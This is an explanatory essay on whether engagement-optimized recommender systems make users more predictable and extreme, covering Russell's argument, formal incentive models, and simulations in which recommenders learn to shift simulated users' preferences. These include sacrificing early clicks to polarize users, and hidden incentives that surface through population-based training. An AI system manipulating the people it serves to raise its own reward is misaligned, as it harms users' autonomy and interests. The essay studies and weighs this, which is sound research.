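# Did engagement algorithms make social media users more predictable and more extreme?

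## What exactly is the claim, and what would have to be true?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look through, so they use software called recommender systems to choose what each user sees and in what order. Platforms tune these systems largely for engagement, meaning the user actions they can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that recommender systems built to maximize clicks had learned to change their users by making them more predictable. He wrote that this pushed people toward the extremes, because people with extreme politics are easier to predict.

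In AI safety, the argument serves as a present-day example of a machine doing harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective. Ashton and Franklin (2022) name Russell's passage as the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. But the argument is also a claim about what happened to real people, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### What a recommender system does

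The usual design has two stages, according to *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. The system first collects candidates. Its data can be laid out as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, where a filled cell records how that user responded to that item. Almost all the cells are empty. In the film data that Netflix used for a well-known prediction contest, the table had 480,000 rows and 17,770 columns, and users had filled about 100 million of its 8.5 billion cells, a little over 1%. The system estimates the missing entries from patterns in the rest, since people who agreed about past films will probably agree about the next one, and uses the estimates to make a shortlist for each user.

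A separate model then scores the shortlist. For each item, it predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching, and the platform combines these predictions into one number. Suppose a platform counts a reply ten times as heavily as a like. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.25. The first post ranks higher because it is more likely to get a reply, even though it is less likely to get a like. Real formulas have many more terms, including survey answers about satisfaction, and companies keep them secret, but Knott and colleagues judged that some form of engagement was still likely to dominate.

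Finally, the platform logs what users did and retrains the system on the log. This creates a loop. Users mostly pick from what the feed offers, so what the system learns about someone in June depends on what it showed that person in May. Designers weaken but do not remove this loop by mixing in items for which the system has no strong prediction, a practice they call exploration. Researchers often compare algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

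### Russell's argument and its versions

Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes most of the short passage in Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell grants that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but says they matter because they reach billions of people directly. Their designers typically set them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item in the feed. Russell says the best way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. A system can show a predictable user items that this user will probably click on, and the clicks bring in money.

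Russell's claim about politics depends on one further premise, that people with more extreme views "tend to be more predictable in which items they will click on". His only support for this in the passage is an aside that it is hard to imagine which articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click. He then says that, in general, the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment" to increase its own reward, and here the environment is the user's mind. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

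Russell has made the argument many times, with varying confidence. A few weeks before the book came out, he, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg stated flatly in a Wired opinion piece, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), that algorithms "modify our tastes to make us ever more predictable" and edge people toward extremes. They wanted regulators to test algorithms as they test medicines, but cited no data for the effect itself. In October 2021 Russell told the Guardian that the algorithms manipulate users so that their choices become more predictable (Davis, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, 2021).

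He repeated the argument that winter in the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. Computing's *Social media* quotes him using the book's sentence about the rational entity that modifies the user's mind. New Statesman (2021) quotes him telling listeners that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable", which is slightly weaker than "tend to be".

Russell is more careful about the outcome in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He still writes that the algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people in pursuit of their long-term objective, but says only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism in many countries". He cites the Wired opinion piece for the manipulation claim.

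The fullest later version is in a 2022 interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, Russell answered that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the data. He added that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also gave people a larger role. The algorithms do not favor any particular opinions, he said, but a clickbait and disinformation industry has grown up around them, and people in it have hijacked the process to create the polarization that suits them.

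Russell's theory is the same in each version: a system rewarded for clicks will learn to make people more likely to click. He varies in how much of the political damage he attributes to this, and in the 2022 version he puts a good share of the blame on people who exploit the software.

### Six links

The claim sounds like one thought, but it contains at least six, and each could fail while others hold.

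1. The objective rewards changing users. A system scored on engagement would score higher over time by shifting what people want, beyond what it gains by matching what they want already.
2. Deployed systems could learn to do so. The software on real platforms had the data and the training method to discover that changing people pays.
3. Users became more predictable. Offered the same set of items as before, they make choices that someone could now forecast more accurately.
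4. Users became more extreme, in the views they hold or in what they watch and read. These are different measures, and a study of one is not a study of the other.
5. The algorithm was the cause. The same people, with a different ranking, would have changed less.
6. It did this because it raised engagement. The system came to behave this way on account of the extra clicks that changed users later supplied.

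Mathematics and simulation can help show what the objective rewards and what software could learn, but finding out whether people changed requires data about people. Attributing a change to the algorithm is harder still, because the algorithm is never the only influence on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes platforms as complex systems in which effects emerge from design and user behavior together. It gives the example of US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A ranking formula contributed to that, but so did the politicians and their audience.

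The last link is the easiest to take for granted. Suppose a recommender is designed only to maximize the chance of the next click. It can show a woman with moderate views a calm article, which she would click 5% of the time, or a furious one, which she would click 8% of the time, so it shows her furious articles every day. After six months her politics have hardened, and they would not have with a different feed, so the algorithm has made her more extreme. But if her click rates are still 5% and 8%, the hardening brought the system no extra clicks, and it would have shown her the same articles even if her views could not change.

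Russell's account requires a system that gives up clicks now to change the user and get more clicks later. Suppose she clicks on the furious article only 4% of the time today, less than on the calm one, but a few months of such articles would raise that rate to 9%. The system would serve her the furious articles anyway. A real system might not face such a clear trade-off, since the same article could get more clicks both now and later. Preventing a system from learning about delayed gains would fix this second case but not the first.

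### Groff's question

In April 2021 Zach Groff posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) on his blog and a discussion forum. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but was surprised by the claim that this is already happening. He argued that making a person more predictable is hard, so whatever a present-day algorithm gains by it should be swamped by noise and by the much larger gains from showing people what they are already inclined to click.

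Presumably, the reason is that the system can credit a video as soon as a user clicks on it, while a slight shift in the user's taste shows up later, spread thinly over hundreds of choices and mixed with everything else going on in that person's life. To learn to shift tastes, an algorithm would have to detect that signal, and the shift would have to be worth more than the clicks lost by not serving the best match. This argument depends on the size of these effects, and it could be wrong. Groff acknowledged that possibility and said he would find it quite scary.

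He also distinguished learning that a channel exists from a shift in preferences, a distinction that much of the public debate skips. If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, that person may click on its next ten videos, which rewards the system for the introduction. A preference shift, by contrast, is a change in what someone would choose from the same items with the same information. Another forum member, Ozzie Gooen, replied that the line is thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. That seems right for political opinions, where learning and changing one's mind are often the same event. But finding a new channel still isn't evidence for the stronger claim that the system changes people to make them click more.

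A commenter called nora argued that the pressure Russell describes is strong if preferences are malleable in this way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it. She thought both conditions probably hold. Another, reallyeli, proposed instead that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and it radicalizes them in the process. He guessed that training would select the same model whether or not the content made anyone more predictable, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. Commenters also disagreed about whether to call either process intentional. They cited an explanatory video, a paper on Facebook notifications and anecdotes about cable news, but no study that had measured the effect. Groff suggested an experiment: give one group a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment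 and see whether the first has become easier to predict. He suspected that there would be no effect.

### What outsiders could test by 2021, and how to read an experiment

Seven months later, Knott and colleagues published their review of the research. Russell belonged to the project behind it but was not an author. Knott and colleagues thought the theoretical models gave grounds for concern, and called the findings on real platforms "very mixed". Some studies found significant harm, some found small effects, and some found none.

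Knott and colleagues discuss two experiments with conflicting results. US volunteers who stayed off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less politically polarized than people who kept using it. But volunteers in Bosnia and Herzegovina who stayed off it during the week of remembrance for the Srebrenica genocide in 2019 had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed on. Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. Internet access spread at a fairly uniform pace across nine Western countries, yet by one set of measures polarization had risen since 2000 only in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. This is evidence against the internet being the main driver, though Knott and colleagues point out that these three countries have different party systems from the other six, which may make the comparison unreliable.

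Their main complaint was that almost everyone who had studied the question had done so from outside the companies, using public data, browser logs, automated accounts or volunteers who changed their own habits. None of these researchers had changed the recommender system itself and measured the effect on its users. Leaving Facebook, for instance, removes the ranking along with friends' posts, adverts and the time spent scrolling, so studying people who leave can't isolate the ranking's effect. The companies constantly run the right kind of experiment, called an A-B test, in which they give two groups of users different versions of the system and compare their behavior, usually engagement. Knott and colleagues wanted governments to persuade companies to measure users' attitudes to harmful content in the same way. Their verdict describes the evidence as of November 2021. Researchers have since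 run experiments that change the ranking for real users on Facebook, Instagram and X, among other platforms.

Such experiments assign feeds to people at random, so the groups start out alike on average, in age and politics and also in traits that nobody recorded. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference. But the experiments change the feed for only some people while the rest of the platform stays the same, so they miss any effect the ranking has on everybody at once, such as encouraging politicians to be rude.

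Many of these studies measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points. A person can come to dislike the other party much more without changing their opinions on issues such as tax or immigration.

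Researchers often state effects in standard deviations so that they can compare results across different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average; when scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of it. If the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points, a small change that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Knott and colleagues warn against dismissing small effects, and compare them to a slightly misaligned steering wheel, which takes a car off a straight road if nobody corrects it. An experiment that lasts a few weeks cannot settle whether feeds work like that.

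## Would a recommender rewarded for clicks gain by changing its users?

A recommender rewarded for clicks would gain by changing a user if the extra clicks she made afterward outweighed the clicks it lost while changing her. Researchers have formalized this tradeoff with a standard model of sequential decisions and with causal diagrams. Both methods describe the highest-scoring strategy, which a real system may never find.

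### Recommendation as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of making one choice after another, when each choice affects the situation in which the next one comes up. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe recommendation as a process of this kind, with five parts:

- The state is the system's record of how its recent recommendations went, for example how many clicks each category of item got in the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
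- The action is the item, or set of items, that the system shows next.
- The reward is a number computed from engagement, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The discount factor, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A click on the next recommendation counts as 1, a click on the one after that as g, then g², and so on. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, the system's total score is

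r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

When g is 0, the recommender is myopic and only the next click matters. It has a long horizon when g is close to 1, and an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis (Sparr, 2022), gives the example of Pac-Man, where eating a power pellet earns few points but lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for high-scoring strategies in such a process.

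The user's opinions are not on that list of five. Kasirzadeh and Evans show why opinions matter with an example of two students. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click if it next shows them both an article about federal politics. Whether a user clicks therefore depends on something outside the record, and reading the articles may change it.

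Kasirzadeh and Evans add this hidden variable to the transition function and leave the reward unchanged. A click is still worth 1 whoever makes it, and changing a user only changes the chance of getting one. The system needs no concept of an opinion, because it would be enough to learn that users with a certain click record go on to click more after a certain series of articles.

### What a control incentive is

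A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable would raise its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work out when this can happen using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly affects what. Each diagram has a decision, a score (which they call utility) and any number of other variables. In their model of a recommender, the choice of posts affects clicks in two ways:

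posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

A recommender can get clicks directly, by showing people things they like, or indirectly, by changing their opinions. Everitt and colleagues use a thought experiment to isolate the indirect route. Suppose the system shows a user a political post, but she has the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical posts instead. If this would change her expected clicks, then posts affect clicks partly through her opinions. Formally, the system has what they call an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for every optimal strategy, given what the system can observe. Here U is the score, E is the expected value, and X_d is the value X would take under some other decision d.

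They then prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score. The incentive needs both parts of the path. A recommender might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it has no control incentive over those initial opinions because it cannot change them. If opinions had no effect on clicks, a system might still change them by accident, but doing so would not get it more clicks. Opinions meet the condition when recommendations shape them and they affect later clicks.

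The theorem establishes only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, and other sets might not. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. Their formal condition also requires only that influencing opinions would change clicks, so it covers opinions that the system would do best to leave as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a requirement that the particular influence must increase the expected reward. They call user tampering "learnable" when a recommender meets this requirement, which depends on the actual quantities involved.

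### What a change costs and what it earns

Suppose a user with moderate politics clicks on 50% of the ordinary items a system shows her and 30% of the partisan ones. Suppose also that seeing ten partisan items in a row would make her partisan, and that she would then click on 90% of such items. The numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off, and real users don't change all at once after ten items.

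A myopic system never starts changing her, because she clicks on only 30% of partisan items at first, compared with 50% of ordinary ones. A system that counts all clicks equally, however far off, would get an expected 3 clicks from the ten partisan items instead of 5 from ordinary ones, a loss of 2. Her click rate is then 90% instead of 50%, so the system gains 0.4 clicks per recommendation and makes up the loss after 5 more. Changing her therefore gains clicks overall if she stays for more than 15 recommendations in all.

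Discounting makes this harder, because the loss comes first. The system loses 0.2 clicks on each of the first ten recommendations and gains 0.4 on every later one. If she never leaves, the discounted totals are:

loss = 0.2 × (1 − g¹⁰) / (1 − g)

gain = 0.4 × g¹⁰ / (1 − g)

The gain exceeds the loss when 0.4g¹⁰ > 0.2(1 − g¹⁰), which simplifies to g¹⁰ > 1/3, or g above about 0.896. At g = 0.85 the recommender does best by leaving her alone, but at g = 0.95 changing her raises its total from 10 discounted clicks to about 13.2.

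The threshold moves if the change is smaller, less certain or slower:

| Case | Clicks lost | Gain per later recommendation | Recommendations to recover the loss | g must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.896 |
| She ends up clicking 55%, not 90% | 2 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.978 |
| Only one user in ten changes | 2 | 0.04 on average | 50 | 0.982 |
| The change takes 100 partisan items | 20 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.989 |

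(Where only one user in ten changes, the system goes back to ordinary items for the other nine.)

Even the highest of these thresholds, g = 0.989, doesn't require a long time horizon. At that value, a click 100 recommendations away counts a third as much as a click now, and someone who scrolls past a few hundred posts a day gets through 100 in an afternoon. A discount factor near 1 makes the gain worth having but no easier to detect among the noise, and that difficulty was part of Zach Groff's objection.

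*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan et al., 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two possible reasons why changed users would click more. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Only the second reason has an obvious connection with political extremes. Under the first, a video site with a lot of football and little chess would gain by turning chess fans into football fans.

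The arithmetic doesn't favor extremism either. If moderates clicked on 90% of the moderate articles they saw, and partisans clicked on only half of what they saw, the same long-horizon system would gain by making partisans more moderate. Russell's conclusion about politics needs the further premise that extreme users click on more of what they are shown.

A recommender can also gain by attracting a larger share of users who are easy to recommend to, a point Kasirzadeh and Evans credit to earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. The average user would then look more partisan, or more fond of football, although no individual had changed.

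### The same change without planning

If the moderate user instead clicks on partisan items 55% of the time from the start, compared with 50% for ordinary ones, a myopic system will show her the partisan items. After ten of them she has changed, and her click rate rises to 90%. She ends up where the long-horizon system would have taken her, but the myopic system never gave up a click along the way. A commenter on Groff's post had proposed much the same mechanism.

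Kasirzadeh and Evans have a definition that separates the two cases. They compare the strategy a system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. The system "exploits" user tampering if the two strategies ever recommend something different in the same state. A long-horizon system exploits tampering when she starts at 30%, because it would have shown her ordinary items if she couldn't change. The myopic system doesn't when she starts at 55%, because it would have shown her the partisan items either way.

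I think this is the right distinction for Russell's claim, but it is hard to apply from outside.

Anyone watching her feed would see her become partisan after a run of partisan items, whichever system had chosen them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a similar problem for designers in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. When a system keeps retraining on its users' behavior, its designers have difficulty telling whether it has learned about the users, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

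Whether a recommender is myopic or plans ahead may not matter much to the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that myopic systems can also influence people in systematically undesirable ways, and that standard engagement measures don't account for changes in preferences, good or bad. A platform could completely change a user's tastes and still score well on those measures, as long as she kept clicking.

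### Predictability and clicks

The example so far is about click rates, but Russell's sentence is about making users more predictable. Other writers also move quickly from one to the other. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, and that a recommender may "therefore" achieve a higher click rate by stirring up strong emotions. The second claim follows from the first only with a further assumption.

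The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy. For a user who clicks with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%, as with a fair coin. A user who clicks on 10% of recommendations has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and anyone who always guesses that she won't click will be right 90% of the time. A user who clicks on 60% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so she is nearly as unpredictable as a coin, but she provides six times as many clicks as the more predictable user from the same number of recommendations.

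In the worked example, predictability and clicks happened to rise together. When the user's click rate went from 50% to 90%, the uncertainty about her clicks fell from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If the partisan items had instead put her off the platform, so that she clicked on only 10% of whatever it showed her, she would be just as predictable, at 0.47 bits, but the system would have lost four fifths of her clicks. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could gain equally from either change, while one rewarded for clicks gains only when her click rate rises to 90%.

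Predictability does increase clicks when it lets the system find items that a user is more likely to click on. Imagine three users, Dana, Ella and Fay, on a site that carries equal amounts of sport and politics. Dana clicks on half of the items about each, so her click rate is 50% whatever the system shows her. Ella clicks on 90% of political items and 10% of sport items. She would click on half of a random mix, as Dana does, but a system that has learned her taste can raise her click rate to 90% by showing her only politics. Fay clicks on 10% of both. Once the topic is known, her clicks are as predictable as Ella's, but her click rate stays at 10% whichever topic the system chooses.

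Ella is valuable because she reliably clicks on a particular topic and the system can identify it. It also helps if her taste stays the same, because otherwise the system wastes recommendations rediscovering her favorite topic.

This is probably what Russell had in mind, given his aside about the die-hard centrist. If so, his premise is that partisans click on their favorite items more often than moderates click on theirs. That might be true, and researchers could measure it. But showing that an algorithm can easily predict partisans' behavior would not establish it, since ignoring nearly everything would also make them predictable.

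A company that sells forecasts can profit directly from making people more predictable. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), who quote Russell's passage in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a platform that wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurance company. It predicts how much each driver in a sample will use its app while driving a week later. During that week, it sends more notifications to some drivers and fewer to others, to push each one toward the predicted figure. The scores then look very accurate, and the drivers it had labeled dangerous have become more dangerous. This platform profits from predictable users even if they reliably do nothing. Shmueli and Tafti call the scenario fictitious and say they offer no new evidence of platforms behaving this way.

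### Learning what users are like, and steering them

Theorists call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives recommendations as an example of predictions that can be self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can make themselves wrong, because drivers flock to a road that was forecast to be clear.

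The mathematical framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the survey its title. In ordinary machine learning, a model's error is its average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead use the error on the data that people generate once the model is in use, which they call performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, θ is its replacement, and D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people produce under each, then

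performative risk of θ = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)]

A system can reduce the first term by learning to predict people as they are now. It can reduce the term in square brackets only by steering them toward behavior that is easier for it to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version about clicks, with invented numbers, half of an item's audience are fans and half are not. If the system forecast a 50% click rate for everybody, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others would click. For every percentage point the forecast is above or below 50%, the true click rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction.

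A system that only learns would first correct its forecast for the fans to 70%. That forecast raises their true rate to 74%. The system then retrains and forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data the model collects never contradict it, even though a different model might have a smaller error. The system has raised the fans' rate by 5 points without any plan to do so. Retraining can fail to settle if forecasts influence people strongly enough.

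A system that took its own influence into account would make more extreme forecasts than at the stable point. It would forecast 83.3% for the fans, of whom 76.7% would click, and 16.7% for the others, of whom 23.3% would click. Both forecasts are too extreme, but they make both groups easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Steering users toward predictability doesn't increase this system's total clicks, because the fans' extra clicks exactly cancel the clicks lost from the others.

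A system can change what people do and still forecast it accurately. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while making forecasts computationally indistinguishable from what happens. It treats the usefulness of these predictors as a separate question.

How much a company could gain by steering people depends on how much it can change their behavior. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a company's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's behavior that any algorithm it could deploy would cause. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a system trained only on past data has an error at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, where L measures how sensitive the error is to changes in behavior. If P is close to zero, the company can gain little from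 steering people that it couldn't get by learning from past data. In their simplified market models, personalization increases a company's power and competition reduces it. In one case, power falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes.

Hardt and colleagues prove the bound for forecasting error, not for clicks, but they note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives too. The distinction also doesn't depend on the system optimizing for the long term. They count choosing between models by A/B test as a way of accounting for the models' influence on people. A company could therefore end up steering its users by testing several models that each optimize only for the short term and keeping whichever one left users most engaged, provided the test ran long enough for them to change.

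Researchers can estimate performative power by experiment, altering the algorithm and recording how much people's behavior changes, without knowing what the company is trying to maximize. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

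## What do simulated recommenders do to simulated users?

Outsiders can't retrain a real feed hundreds of times and check what its users want after each run, so researchers simulate both the recommender and its users. The recommender learns from the users' responses, and the users change in response to what they see, according to a rule the researchers choose. Critics object that such simulations assume what they find, because a good learning algorithm will change its users if someone invents users it can get more reward by changing. The usual reply is that the simulations prove this is possible, because ordinary software finds the strategy from feedback without anyone describing it. That reply is sound, but its strength depends on how much of each result the designers put in by hand.

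### Learning to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user is just a set of three probabilities, one for clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
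| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These users change only when they see an article from the opposing side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the program multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, while the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

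The recommender gets one point per click, and later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones (discount factor g = 0.999). It tracks how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked, but has no information about which of the five users it is serving. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error.

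After training, the recommender's strategy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of a session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's responses indicated whether she was left-wing, right-wing or centrist. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when these users were more likely to click on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist mostly centrist articles. It used the same strategy on four new users who were not part of its training.

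Whether showing the strong-left user right-wing articles first increases her expected total clicks depends on the polarizing factor. If the factor is always 1.2, four right-wing articles would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to the 75% ceiling. The expected number of clicks would be 0.4 from those four articles and 19.5 from the other 26, or 19.9 in all, compared with 12 if the recommender had shown her only left-wing articles. With a factor of 1.02, no number of right-wing articles would increase the total.

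The choice of algorithm also made the result likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the deep-learning versions used in industry, it provably converges toward the best strategy. Once tampering was the best strategy, the recommender was likely to find it. They say it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with deep Q-learning.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their system with a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. They consider the result a further reason to worry, because their system kept learning to polarize people even though a policy that didn't exploit tampering earned about as much reward. But the crude recommender would also have polarized people, by accident. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2,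 those three raise the strong-left user from 40% to 69%.

The simulation supports part of Russell's account. A system rewarded only for clicks accepted fewer of them early on to change its users, and it had no explicit model of their opinions. But the centrist could not become partisan, whatever the system showed, and the partisans never clicked less on other content as they became more polarized.

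### Making users less random

Carroll and colleagues built a simulation around Russell's idea that recommenders benefit from making people predictable. They represent a user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Users choose from each selection with some randomness, and the amount depends on where their preferences lie. They are least random around 80° and 270°, and much less random at 270° than at 80°. Under the choice rule, a user offered an even mix of everything would average about 0.45 in engagement per choice at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°. All users start near 130°, much closer to the lower-engagement point at 80°.

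The simulated users drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to be an exaggerated version of the current one. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by showing them a lot of one thing. Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic system (g = 0) and a long-horizon one (g = 0.99). With a random feed, users' preferences drifted mostly toward 80°. The long-horizon system concentrated them around 270° instead, and the myopic system did so less strongly.

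Carroll and colleagues then judged the users' choices by three standards: the preferences they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
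| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got about 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what its users chose had no net value when judged by their initial tastes.

The penalty in the last two rows is a proposed remedy. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change in preferences. They list a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and penalize departures from them. One is no change at all. The other is the drift under a random feed, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. For each, the penalty is

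engagement judged by actual preferences − engagement judged by safe preferences

added up over the items the user chose. If a system has changed someone into a person who loves what it shows her, but her unchanged self would have disliked it, the penalty is large. Combining the two penalties with ordinary engagement amounts to training the system on a weighted sum of the first three columns, and Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight.

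With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to both their initial and their random-feed preferences. Its high total is partly expected, because it was trained to maximize that total. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call slight. They also acknowledge that nobody wants a system that actively keeps people's preferences static, which the penalty for departing from initial preferences would encourage on its own. A different penalty, for harmful content, may not change the best recommendation policy at all if the designer ignores how preferences respond to recommendations, according to *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024).

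Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this. They also had every user pick something from every selection. That excludes people who are predictable because they ignore nearly everything, so in this simulation greater predictability always makes users more rewarding to the system.

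### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

In both simulations, the designers chose to train a long-horizon recommender. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system designed only to predict well in the present could change what it predicts. They call an incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn the behavior that improves its score, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

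Their simplest test has a system predict two random numbers that both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the system guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, so it lowers the total error over the two rounds if the other number's variance is larger than 0.25. Ordinary training doesn't produce this strategy because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the current round, and the high guess increases that error.

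Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second training process that compares whole learners. They used population-based training, in which many copies of the system learn side by side. At intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to guess high gets easier data, scores better and spreads through the population. With large populations, the system often learned to guess high, even though each copy still trained only on its current error and the measure of success stayed the same.

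This can also happen without an outer loop. In another test, a learner chose each round between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned half a point more at once but cost a full point on the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should have ignored the later cost and defected. Yet with plain Q-learning and no outer loop, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates just after cooperating, so it attributes to its current choice the higher reward that came from cooperating in the previous round. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will behave myopically.

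Another experiment simulated a news site whose recommender was trained to predict which kind of article each user would click. Showing a user an article always increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often the more they liked the top article. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed both the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience.

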